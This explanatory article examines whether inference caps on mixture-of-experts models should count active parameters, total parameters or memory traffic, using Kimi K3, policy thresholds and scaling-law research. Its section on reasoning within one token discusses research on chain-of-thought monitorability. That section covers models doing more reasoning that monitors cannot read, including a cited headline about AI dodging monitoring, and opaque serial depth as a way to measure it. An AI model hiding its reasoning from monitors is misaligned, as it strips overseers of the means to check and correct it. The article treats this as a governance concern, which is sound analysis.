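# Active or Total Parameters: What an Inference Cap Should Count in Mixture-of-Experts Models

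## Why does a mixture-of-experts model have two sizes?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that stores many more weights than it uses on any one piece of input, so it has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token (a word or piece of a word). Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters, about 27 times its 104 billion active ones, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. A rule that limits a model's size or cost at inference (when it runs, as opposed to when its developer trains it) has to state which size it means or count something else.

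Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training and stores, and running the model mostly means multiplying and adding with them. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOPs is the plural, while FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. A per-token cap limits what a model may use to process one token.

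A dense model uses all its weights on every token, so its total and active parameter counts are the same. The counts differ when a model leaves most of its weights idle on each token.

### One token's path through a layer

The model first turns a token into a list of numbers, 7,168 of them in Kimi K3, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms the result for each token separately. A dense model has one such network per layer, while a mixture-of-experts model has many, called experts, and a router, a small learned component that picks the experts for each token. Attention and the rest of the model are usually still shared, as Sebastian Raschka explains in an introduction to the design, so most of the extra weights are in the experts.

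The usual method is top-k routing: every token gets the k experts with the highest scores. Many models also have shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router picks. The output of the layer is then

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x) + \sum_j S_j(x)$$

where x is the token's list of numbers as it enters the layer, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, g_i(x) is the weight that the router gives to that output, and S_j(x) is the output of shared expert j.

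Suppose a layer has four experts, k = 2, and router scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The first and third experts run, and the other two do no computation. Dividing the two selected scores by their sum, 1.5, gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The layer adds 0.6 times the first expert's output, 0.4 times the third's, and the shared experts' output.

Kimi K3 does this on a larger scale and with some refinements. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *GC-MoE K3*, which aims to make them run faster. The router multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers by a matrix to produce 896 scores, one per routed expert, and maps each score to the range between 0 and 1. It then adds a learned or adjusted correction to each score and selects the 16 experts with the highest results. The correction affects only this selection. The layer weights the selected experts' outputs by their uncorrected scores, rescaled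 to sum to one. Raschka lists such corrections among the methods for keeping a few popular experts from receiving most of the tokens.

The routed experts in Kimi K3 also work on a compressed version of the token. A separate matrix shrinks the token's list of numbers from 7,168 to 3,584 before it reaches these experts. The layer sums their weighted outputs, normalises the sum and expands it back to 7,168 numbers. Two shared experts process the uncompressed list, and the layer adds their outputs at the end.

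The router chooses experts separately for each token and in each layer, so two neighbouring words can use different experts. Weights that sit idle for one token are worth storing because other tokens can use them. During training, every expert can receive tokens and learn from them, and the model can hold more learned functions than a dense network with similar arithmetic per token. Raschka cautions that the extra capacity does not guarantee higher quality, and that the name "expert" can mislead, since experts do not necessarily specialise in subjects such as mathematics, code or grammar. With plain top-k routing, every token runs the same number of experts, though some newer designs let the router vary the amount of computation with the input.

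### Two FLOPs per active parameter

Almost all of a model's weights are in matrices, which the layers multiply by the token's list of numbers. Each weight multiplies one number from the list, and the layer adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a matrix with N weights takes about 2N FLOPs per token. Idle experts use no FLOPs, so a forward pass, meaning one run of a token through the whole model, takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter.

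A single routed expert in one layer of Kimi K3 has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million weights, and costs about 66 million FLOPs each time it runs. For the whole model the rule gives

- 2 × 104 billion, or about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, for Kimi K3 as built;
- 2 × 2.8 trillion, or 5.6 × 10¹² FLOPs per token, for a dense model of the same total size.

The rule is approximate and errs in both directions. A model stores a table with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, but it only looks up one vector for each input token, which takes almost no arithmetic. Counting the whole table as active therefore overstates the work slightly. Attention causes a larger error by making the rule understate the work, because comparing a new token with all the earlier ones takes arithmetic that involves no stored weights and grows with the length of the text.

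SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page on the model's architecture and speed, gives the dimensions needed to calculate how much attention adds to the model's compute per token. Of the 93 layers, 69 use a form of attention whose compute per token stays the same as the text grows. The other 24 compare the new token with every earlier token, using 96 parallel units called attention heads in each layer. For each earlier token, a head compares 192 numbers and then mixes 128, which adds up to about 1.5 million FLOPs over all 24 layers. After 10,000 tokens of text, attention adds about 7% to the 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOPs from the active weights. At the model's limit of about a million tokens, it adds roughly 1.5 × 10¹² FLOPs, seven times as much as the active weights. A cap in FLOPs per token therefore needs to specify either a text length or that it counts only arithmetic with weights.

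Developers have reason to reduce this computation whether or not there is a cap. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the October 2026 successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses a sparse form of attention that needs less computation in some of those layers.

### Why the two active shares differ

Kimi K3 runs 16 of its 896 routed experts on each token, or 1.8%, so its sparsity, the share of experts it doesn't use, is 98.2%. But it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights on each token, or 3.7%, about twice the share of experts.

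The difference comes from the parts of the model that always run. Write A for the weights in those parts, P for the weights in one expert (summed over all layers), E for the number of routed experts and k for the number the router picks. Then

$$\text{total} = A + E\,P \qquad\qquad \text{active} = A + k\,P$$

A appears in full on both sides, so the active share of weights is always larger than k/E.

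Kimi K3's published dimensions allow a rough breakdown of its weights. Ninety-two of its layers each have 896 routed experts of 33 million weights, and one layer is dense. The routed experts therefore contain 2.72 trillion weights, about 97% of the model. For each token, 16 of them run in each layer, which adds up to about 49 billion weights across the 92 layers. The other 55 billion active weights, more than half of the active total, run on every token regardless of what the router chooses. Around 12 billion of these are in the shared experts and 5 billion in the matrices that compress and expand the token. The dense layer, the routers, the vocabulary tables and the part that processes images account for about 4 billion. Nearly all of the remaining 35 billion or so are in attention.

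Outsiders can easily misjudge a model's active parameter count. Before Moonshot AI disclosed the count for Kimi K3, the article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated it at 50 billion, which is 16/896 of 2.8 trillion. The actual count was twice that. A regulator who knew only the total size and the number of experts could make the same mistake.

### How the sizes have moved apart

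The table gives the two sizes of some well-known models, in rough order of release. All are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for download or has announced that it will. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their flagship models.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 27.6% |
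| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | 3.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

From Mixtral to Kimi K3, the total parameter count grew about 60-fold and the active count eightfold. Most of the fall in the active share came between Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, and the share has since stayed between 3% and 6%. Kimi K3 has a higher active share than Kimi K2, although it runs a smaller fraction of its experts (16 of 896, against 8 of 384). *MoRE* (2026), a paper on cheaper routers, describes a general trend towards higher sparsity and smaller experts.

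Developers can widen the gap between total and active parameters by adding experts. A.X K2, a Korean model, has 256 routed experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters for both models. Going by the dimensions in the report, the 64 additional experts per layer hold about 170 billion weights. The total rose by that much, to 688 billion, while the arithmetic per token barely changed.

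Published sizes are approximate. DeepSeek lists V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, but SemiAnalysis notes that the model card for the finished release of August 2026 lists 1.7 trillion. For Kimi K2, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters, while the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 32.6 billion. Raschka says developers follow no fixed convention, and advises checking whether an active count includes the shared experts, dense layers, vocabulary tables and output layer. In Kimi K3, the input and output tables hold about 2.3 billion weights, or 2% of the active count. Their share would be larger in a small model with a large vocabulary. Model names can also mislead. Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, not the 56 billion its name suggests, because its eight experts share one set of attention weights.

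Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world when its weights came out, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), which also reported a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 2.4 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same base model with more training, and both its sizes are unchanged. Mistral Large 4 is smaller, with 1 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Elon Musk said in April 2026 that models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters were in training, either of which might become Grok 5, but Grok 5 was still unreleased on December 7, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk's figures are total parameter counts, so nobody could work out from them how much computation either model would use per token.

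### Three things a cap could count

An inference cap could count active FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a model performs with its active weights to process one token. Kimi K3 uses about 2.1 × 10¹¹ active FLOPs per token. This count does not depend on how many idle experts the model stores.

A cap could instead count total parameters, all 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3's case. Idle experts still need memory because the next token may be routed to them. By 问舟's figures, the model takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on systems of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. So total size affects who can run a model at all, even when each token needs little computation.

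The remaining candidate is memory traffic, the number of bytes moved from memory to the processor per token. A chip must fetch a weight before multiplying by it, and the fetching often takes longer than the multiplying. Kimi K3 stores its routed experts at 4 bits per weight, but according to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot AI left other parts uncompressed, including attention and the shared experts. If those parts take 16 bits per weight, a server that handles one token at a time must read roughly 130 gigabytes per token, over four-fifths of it from the parts that always run. Servers normally process a batch, a group of tokens that often come from different users, and the traffic per token then depends on how many tokens share each fetched weight. Storing the same weights in fewer bits reduces memory traffic without changing the parameter counts or the number of arithmetic operations.

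## What would an inference cap limit, and how do existing rules and proposals count sparse models?

A regulator could want an inference cap for at least three purposes: to limit the total work a model does on a task, the reasoning it can do without writing anything down, or how much it knows. Total work depends on active FLOPs and the number of tokens. Silent reasoning depends largely on how many sequential operations a model can do between two written tokens, which active FLOPs only loosely track. Knowledge is stored in the weights, so a cap meant to limit it would count total parameters. None of these purposes directly calls for limiting memory traffic, which has more to do with speed and cost.

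No law in force appears to cap compute per token. Existing laws set thresholds for training. The one detailed inference proposal discussed here, by Anthony Aguirre, would limit operations per second.

### Total work on a task

Many current models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model has N_active active parameters and processes T tokens for a task, its work is roughly

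$$W \approx 2\,N_{\text{active}}\,T$$

plus the arithmetic for attention. A task of 10,000 tokens costs Kimi K3 about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. A per-token cap restricts N_active but leaves T free, so a developer can halve the size of the model, double the length of the chain of thought and do the same amount of work.

A regulator who cares about total work would therefore need to define a task and set a budget for all of it. One request can start parallel attempts, calls to other models and agents that run for hours. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) pointed out the same gap in training thresholds: developers often combine several models in one product, and policymakers had not settled whether a threshold applied to each model or to the whole system.

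Longer reasoning can substitute for a good deal of training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates this tradeoff from public benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The analysis groups models by training compute and tokens used, then averages the ten best scores in each group. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOPs needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

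Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude (a factor of 10) of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) more inference, but the two token counts give a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

These figures are also counts of tokens, and a model trained with less compute usually uses fewer FLOPs per token. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule for dense models, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the weights. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.6 times the FLOPs. Real models depart from that rule, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the exchange increases FLOPs less than tokens.

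The exchange has limits, because in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher with the same number. The analysis leaves out repeated sampling, in which a developer runs a model many times and keeps the best answer. It also concerns training compute, which a per-token cap doesn't restrict, so a developer can train a small model for longer and then let it write more.

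### Reasoning within one token

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only so much reasoning in one forward pass (a single step of computation), so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in. People or other models can monitor that text for signs of trouble, but they can't read the reasoning inside a forward pass in the same way. A cap could aim to limit how much reasoning a model does there.

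It has grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models in the test had managed only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes or less.

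Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with what models can do without a chain of thought, and called on all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

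That is a problem for any per-token cap, because a developer can lower perplexity with more or better training data without changing the arithmetic per token. At best, the cap could limit the part of silent reasoning that comes from architecture.

#### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth measures the architectural part more directly than any parameter count. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break a model's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers each. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the result of the previous one, where a chain ends whenever it reaches something a person can read, such as a written token.

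Operations that can happen at the same time don't lengthen the chain. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at once, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n. The paper's example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply a simple function. The second takes 4, because it must also add four products. The output layer takes 3 to multiply and add, which brings the depth to 9.

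Experts in the same layer run in parallel, so adding experts makes the computation wider but adds little to its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their automatic calculator on a mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active and 91 billion total parameters and got a depth of 4,096. For the dense Gemma 3 12B, which does a similar amount of arithmetic per token, they got 11,268, or 8,754 when they calculated it by hand. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones.

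This comparison supports only weak conclusions. The calculation for the sparse model assumed 512 tokens of text, while the one for Gemma assumed the longest text the model accepts. That difference matters little, because cutting the text to 512 tokens in the hand-derived formula for Gemma 3 12B, 8,482 + 16 log₂ T, only lowers the depth from 8,754 to 8,626. The larger problem is that the sparse design has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, and a dense model with 28 layers would also be shallow.

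Another pair of models shows the opposite pattern. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which also used an automatic calculator, gives an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a sparse model with about 4 billion active parameters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator gave a much lower bound of 14,856 for the dense Gemma 3 27B. These two models also differ in more than sparsity, and such calculators produce only upper bounds.

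A formula from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, makes it clearer what drives depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of elementary operations and a more specific test of what counts as readable. For a standard model they get

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

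where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and S is the number of tokens of text. The brackets around the logarithms mean rounding up. Total parameters and the number of experts don't appear.

Active FLOPs don't appear in the formula either, and a developer could exploit that. For a model with 60 layers, a list of 8,192 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens of text, the formula gives a depth of 60 × 86, or 5,160. If the developer halves the list to 4,096 numbers, each layer needs about a quarter of the weights. The model can then have 240 layers for the same arithmetic, and its depth rises to 240 × 82, or 19,680. A cap on active FLOPs would allow both models, although the second has nearly four times the depth of the first.

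Developers of open-weight models haven't gone far in this direction. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Kimi K3 is an exception, but its unusually high depth per layer comes from its form of attention, not its experts. DeepSeek V4-Pro also scores high because it has long chains of operations that use very few FLOPs, a result that Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition.

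Looped and latent-reasoning models would further widen the gap between parameter counts and computation. A looped model runs the same layers several times on each token, which multiplies depth and arithmetic without adding weights. A cap on active or total parameters would not limit these repeated passes, but a cap on FLOPs would if it counted every pass. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing a token, so it can take many steps without producing text. A cap on FLOPs per token would have to count all of those steps toward the next written token, or it would not limit how long the model could reason before writing it.

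A regulator worried about silent reasoning would do best to limit depth itself, which the developer can calculate from the design before training starts. Among the counts discussed, active FLOPs are the closest substitute, since every additional layer requires some arithmetic.

This purpose can also conflict with a limit on total work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares a larger model at low reasoning effort with a smaller model at higher effort. The smaller model can reach similar ability and is easier to monitor, but uses more inference compute. A tight budget for the whole task would therefore favour the larger model, with less visible reasoning, while a tight per-token cap would favour the smaller one.

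### How much a model knows

A model's unaided knowledge has to fit in its weights, including those of experts that are idle on most tokens. An expert unused for one question may hold a fact needed for the next. Active FLOPs are a poor measure of how much knowledge a model can hold, because extra experts such as those in A.X K2 add weights but almost no arithmetic per token.

Total parameters are the natural count here, although strictly the limit is in bits. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 can't hold more than about 1.4 terabytes of information, however long Moonshot AI trains it, and it may not use all of that space for facts. A cap on size also doesn't affect which facts a developer puts in. A small model specialised in virology could contain more information about dangerous pathogens than a general model many times its size.

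Hooker notes that models can also get outside knowledge for few or no additional training FLOPs through retrieval systems, which search documents and add what they find to the model's input. Users can also paste whole books into models that accept long texts. Hooker worries that such additions bypass training thresholds, citing biology and cybersecurity as examples, but they bypass a cap on total parameters just as easily.

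### Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, proposed in 2025 to prohibit any model that exceeds 10²⁷ FLOPs in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s at inference, until countries agree to lift the limit. The definitions are in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany an essay by Aguirre:

- The compute causal graph of an output contains every digital computation whose result, if changed, could change that output. It reaches back through inference, training and data preparation, and through any other AI models that supplied data. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.
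- Training compute is all the compute in the causal graph of a neural network.
- Output compute is all the compute in the causal graph of one output, including training.
- The inference compute rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

Aguirre doesn't mention mixture-of-experts models there, but the definitions can settle how to treat an expert that the router didn't select. The expert does no arithmetic on the current token, so it adds nothing to the inference compute rate. The router's scoring of that expert does count, because a different score could have changed the selection. In Kimi K3, scoring all 896 experts in each of 92 layers takes about 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token, or 0.6% of the total.

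An idle expert's training belongs in the output compute. During training, the expert's results on other tokens influenced how the training software adjusted the router, the attention weights and the shared experts, all of which helped to produce the current output. Only the last adjustments to the idle expert could be left out, because they affected nothing else. Even those count if the output is long enough that some token uses the expert. If Kimi K3's router spread tokens evenly, a given expert would have about a one-in-six chance of staying idle for 100 tokens, and about one in 67 million for 1,000 tokens.

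But the same training compute is part of every output, so it cancels out when one subtracts one output's total from the next. Aguirre's rate therefore treats a sparse model by its active FLOPs. The choice makes a large difference to how much Kimi K3 could produce:

- Counting active weights, 10²⁰ ÷ (2.1 × 10¹¹) gives about 4.8 × 10⁸ tokens per second.
- Counting all stored weights as if they ran, 10²⁰ ÷ (5.6 × 10¹²) gives about 1.8 × 10⁷ tokens per second.

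Neither figure limits how much computation a model does per token. A model with 100 times the active weights of Kimi K3 would comply if it produced fewer than about 4.8 million tokens per second.

It is also unclear whose tokens to add together. For a model that runs at a steady rate, Keep the Future Human suggests approximating the inference compute rate by the total speed of the computing cluster, which counts all the cluster's users together. Under the definition, however, two conversations that don't influence each other are separate series of outputs, each with its own rate. One conversation with Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second uses about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a ten-millionth of the limit. A per-conversation cap would therefore hardly restrict any current model, while a cluster-wide cap would restrict how many copies of a model a company can run in one place.

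The cluster version is also stricter than the rated speed implies. Chips often sit idle during inference while data loads from memory, so a cluster performs fewer operations per second than its rating. A cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would therefore produce fewer than 4.8 × 10⁸ tokens per second when running Kimi K3.

### How laws measure size

The table lists the main numerical thresholds in the laws and proposals discussed here.

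| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | Parameters | 1 billion | Suggests a general-purpose model, if the developer also used a large amount of data |
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | Training compute | 10²³ FLOPs | Indicates a general-purpose model, if it can generate language, images or video |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOPs | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties |
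| California's SB 53 | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and safety duties |
| US executive order of 2023, since rescinded | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Reporting to the government |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | Training compute | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOPs | Oversight above the lower figure, prohibition above the higher |
| Aguirre's proposal | Training compute and inference rate | 10²⁷ FLOPs and 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Prohibition |

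Only Aguirre's proposal has a number for inference. US export rules for chips concern the hardware, not what a model spends on a token.

Recital 98, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, contains the billion-parameter figure. Annex XIII lists the number of parameters first among the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, along with training data, training compute, benchmark results and number of users. Neither passage distinguishes active from total parameters. The distinction rarely matters at a billion parameters. Kimi K3, for example, far exceeds that figure on either count, but a small model with 5 billion total and 500 million active parameters would exceed it only on the total count. Annex XIII sets no parameter threshold, so the Commission could consider either number.

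The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rely instead on training compute, which reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data. For a sparse model, this amounts to counting active parameters, because idle experts use no compute. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and about 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. Ruiloba Portilla uses the same relation to estimate a sparse model's active parameters, dividing training compute by six times the number of training tokens.

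On this basis, a model of Kimi K3's dimensions would cross the EU's 10²⁵ threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training, compared with 0.6 trillion for a dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer can therefore add many experts without coming closer to a training threshold, provided the active parameters and the training data stay the same.

### Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds

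In July 2024, when the US order was still in effect and the EU had just adopted its Act, Hooker argued that the thresholds in both were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Small models were overtaking much larger ones, and training compute left out what developers could gain from techniques applied at inference. Hooker cited an estimate that some of these techniques produced gains of 5 to 20 times the base level. One advantage of measuring FLOPs was that the count doesn't depend on the hardware.

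Hooker also observed in the essay that policymakers had not specified how to count mixture-of-experts models, and asked whether a developer should report the compute for every expert or only for those active at inference. Hooker recommended counting all of it, because the model's performance depends on all the experts.

That is the sensible answer for training, and the difference is substantial. Routed experts account for about 49 billion of Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, and so nearly half of its training compute. If Moonshot AI could leave out the training of all routed experts except the 16 per layer that run on a given token, its reported total would fall by about 46%, assuming every expert had received an equal share of the tokens.

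The recommendation is hard to apply directly to inference. Total training FLOPs include every expert's computation, because each expert processed the tokens it received, but the total for one token at inference includes only the selected experts. Hooker's reason, that performance depends on all the experts, would support counting total parameters at inference, but the essay doesn't propose doing so.

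Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds also applies to inference caps. If developers keep getting more ability from the same compute, a strict cap will be loose a few years later. Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the distribution of models released each year, and an index of several measures in place of compute alone. Keep the Future Human proposes letting an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve.

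## Which count better predicts what a model can do?

Among models trained on similar data, the total parameter count is the better guide to how well a model predicts text and how many facts it can recall. The active count matters more for multi-step reasoning, but experimental results differ on how much, and the models tested were far smaller than Kimi K3.

Many of these experiments measure pretraining loss. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better for both.

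### Adding experts lowers the loss

Clark and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. Their model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters matched a dense model with 1.3 billion, according to Solmaz (2026), *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*, an AI-assisted summary of a talk by the head of the chip company MatX. Pope described the result as 64 times the parameters for a fourfold gain in effective size. Both figures are a little high, since 1.3 billion is 3.5 times 370 million, and adding experts doesn't multiply the attention weights. The idle weights clearly helped, but each one helped much less than an active weight.

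Clark and colleagues also found that sparse models' advantage over dense models shrank as models grew. Ludziejewski and colleagues disputed this in 2024, arguing that the decline came partly from training every model on the same number of tokens and keeping the experts the same size. When they used smaller experts and trained larger models for longer, sparse models outperformed dense ones at every compute budget. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) recounts this exchange and reports a larger set of experiments on the same question.

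Abnar and colleagues trained models at seven levels of sparsity, from 0% (dense) to 98%, with five training budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOPs. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss as long as their total size could grow. As sparsity increased, the best total size rose and the best active size fell. Part of the gain came from training on more data, because a model with fewer active parameters processes more tokens on the same training budget. When the researchers also fixed the total size, too much sparsity raised the loss of the smaller models. A dense model was best at most budgets for total sizes up to about 500 million parameters.

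They summarised the results in a formula for the loss:

$$L = a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta} + c\,(1-S)^{-\lambda} + d\,N^{-\gamma}(1-S)^{-\delta} + e$$

N is the total parameter count, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the sparsity. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

- The first term falls as the total count grows, whether the new weights are active or idle (α is about 0.60).
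- The second falls as the training data grows (β is about 0.40).
- The third depends only on sparsity. Since λ is negative, about −0.17, this term gets smaller as a model gets sparser, from 0.46 for a dense model to 0.31 at 90% sparsity.
- In the fourth, δ and γ are both about 0.16, so the term is roughly d divided by (1−S)N raised to that power. (1−S)N approximates the active parameter count, so this term falls as the active count grows.
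- The last, e, is 0.94, which no change in size, data or sparsity removes.

The fitted constants allow a rough comparison of the two counts, starting from a dense model with 100 million weights and keeping the training data the same. Adding experts until the model has 1 billion weights at 90% sparsity leaves about 100 million active and lowers the predicted loss by 0.36, which cuts perplexity by about 30%. A dense model with 1 billion weights lowers the predicted loss by 0.49. The sparse model therefore gets over 70% of the improvement with about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, and a cap on active FLOPs would not prevent this gain.

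The formula is less reliable for very sparse models. It explains 99% of the variation in loss among the models the researchers used to fit it, but only 68% among models with 98% sparsity, which they held back as a test. Kimi K3 has about that sparsity.

Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, compared the two counts directly. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on the same number of tokens. The total count alone explained 92.6% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, and the active count alone explained 64.1%. Such percentages depend on how widely each count varied in the sample, so their fitted rule is more informative:

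$$L \propto N_{\text{total}}^{-0.052}\; n^{0.023}\; k^{-0.018}$$

Here n is the number of experts and k is the number that run on each token. Doubling the number of experts nearly doubles the total count, leaves the active count unchanged and lowers the loss by about 2%. Enlarging the layers until both counts double lowers the loss by about 3.5%. By this rule, more than half the benefit of doubling a model's size comes without any extra active weights.

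In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with up to 300 million active and 6.6 billion total parameters. At each active size, the loss kept falling as they added expert weights, even when the layers held 128 times as many expert weights as a token used. However, models with only 10 or 20 million active parameters benefited from experts only when trained on 5 to 20 times as much data. The researchers also split a dense model's feed-forward network into smaller parts that all ran on every token. This changed neither parameter count and made the models worse, which suggests that sparse models gain from the extra weights and not from the division into experts. The paper recommends that designers choose the number of experts to fill the available memory.

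Kimi K2's developers also reported gains from higher sparsity at a fixed active size, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied more than 670 models, each with 288 experts, 8 of which ran per token. Because those numbers were fixed, the ratio of total to active parameters could rise only if experts made up a larger share of the active weights, and attention and the dense layers a smaller one. Loss hardly changed when the ratio was between 18 and 25. This result concerns the balance between experts and the other layers. It has little bearing on whether to add more experts, so it does not contradict the previous point.

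In *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) held compute per token and sparsity fixed and varied how much of the compute went to experts rather than attention. The loss had a clear minimum, and the best share for experts grew with the training budget. Two models that use the same number of FLOPs per token can therefore differ in quality because one divides them better between experts and attention.

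A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), gives active parameters a larger role. It derives an upper bound on a model's error with three parts. The first comes from limits on how closely the model can approximate the right answer, and it shrinks as the active count grows but doesn't depend on the total. The second reflects limited training data, and the third is a routing penalty that rises slowly with the number of experts. But because an upper bound only limits how large the error can be, extra experts could still reduce the actual error, as they did in the experiments.

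### Phone books and shortest paths

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a lower loss doesn't show which abilities have improved. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested recall and reasoning separately in *Mixture of Parrots*, using two artificial tasks. They trained 12-layer dense and sparse models. The sparse models had 8 to 64 experts per layer and ran two per token.

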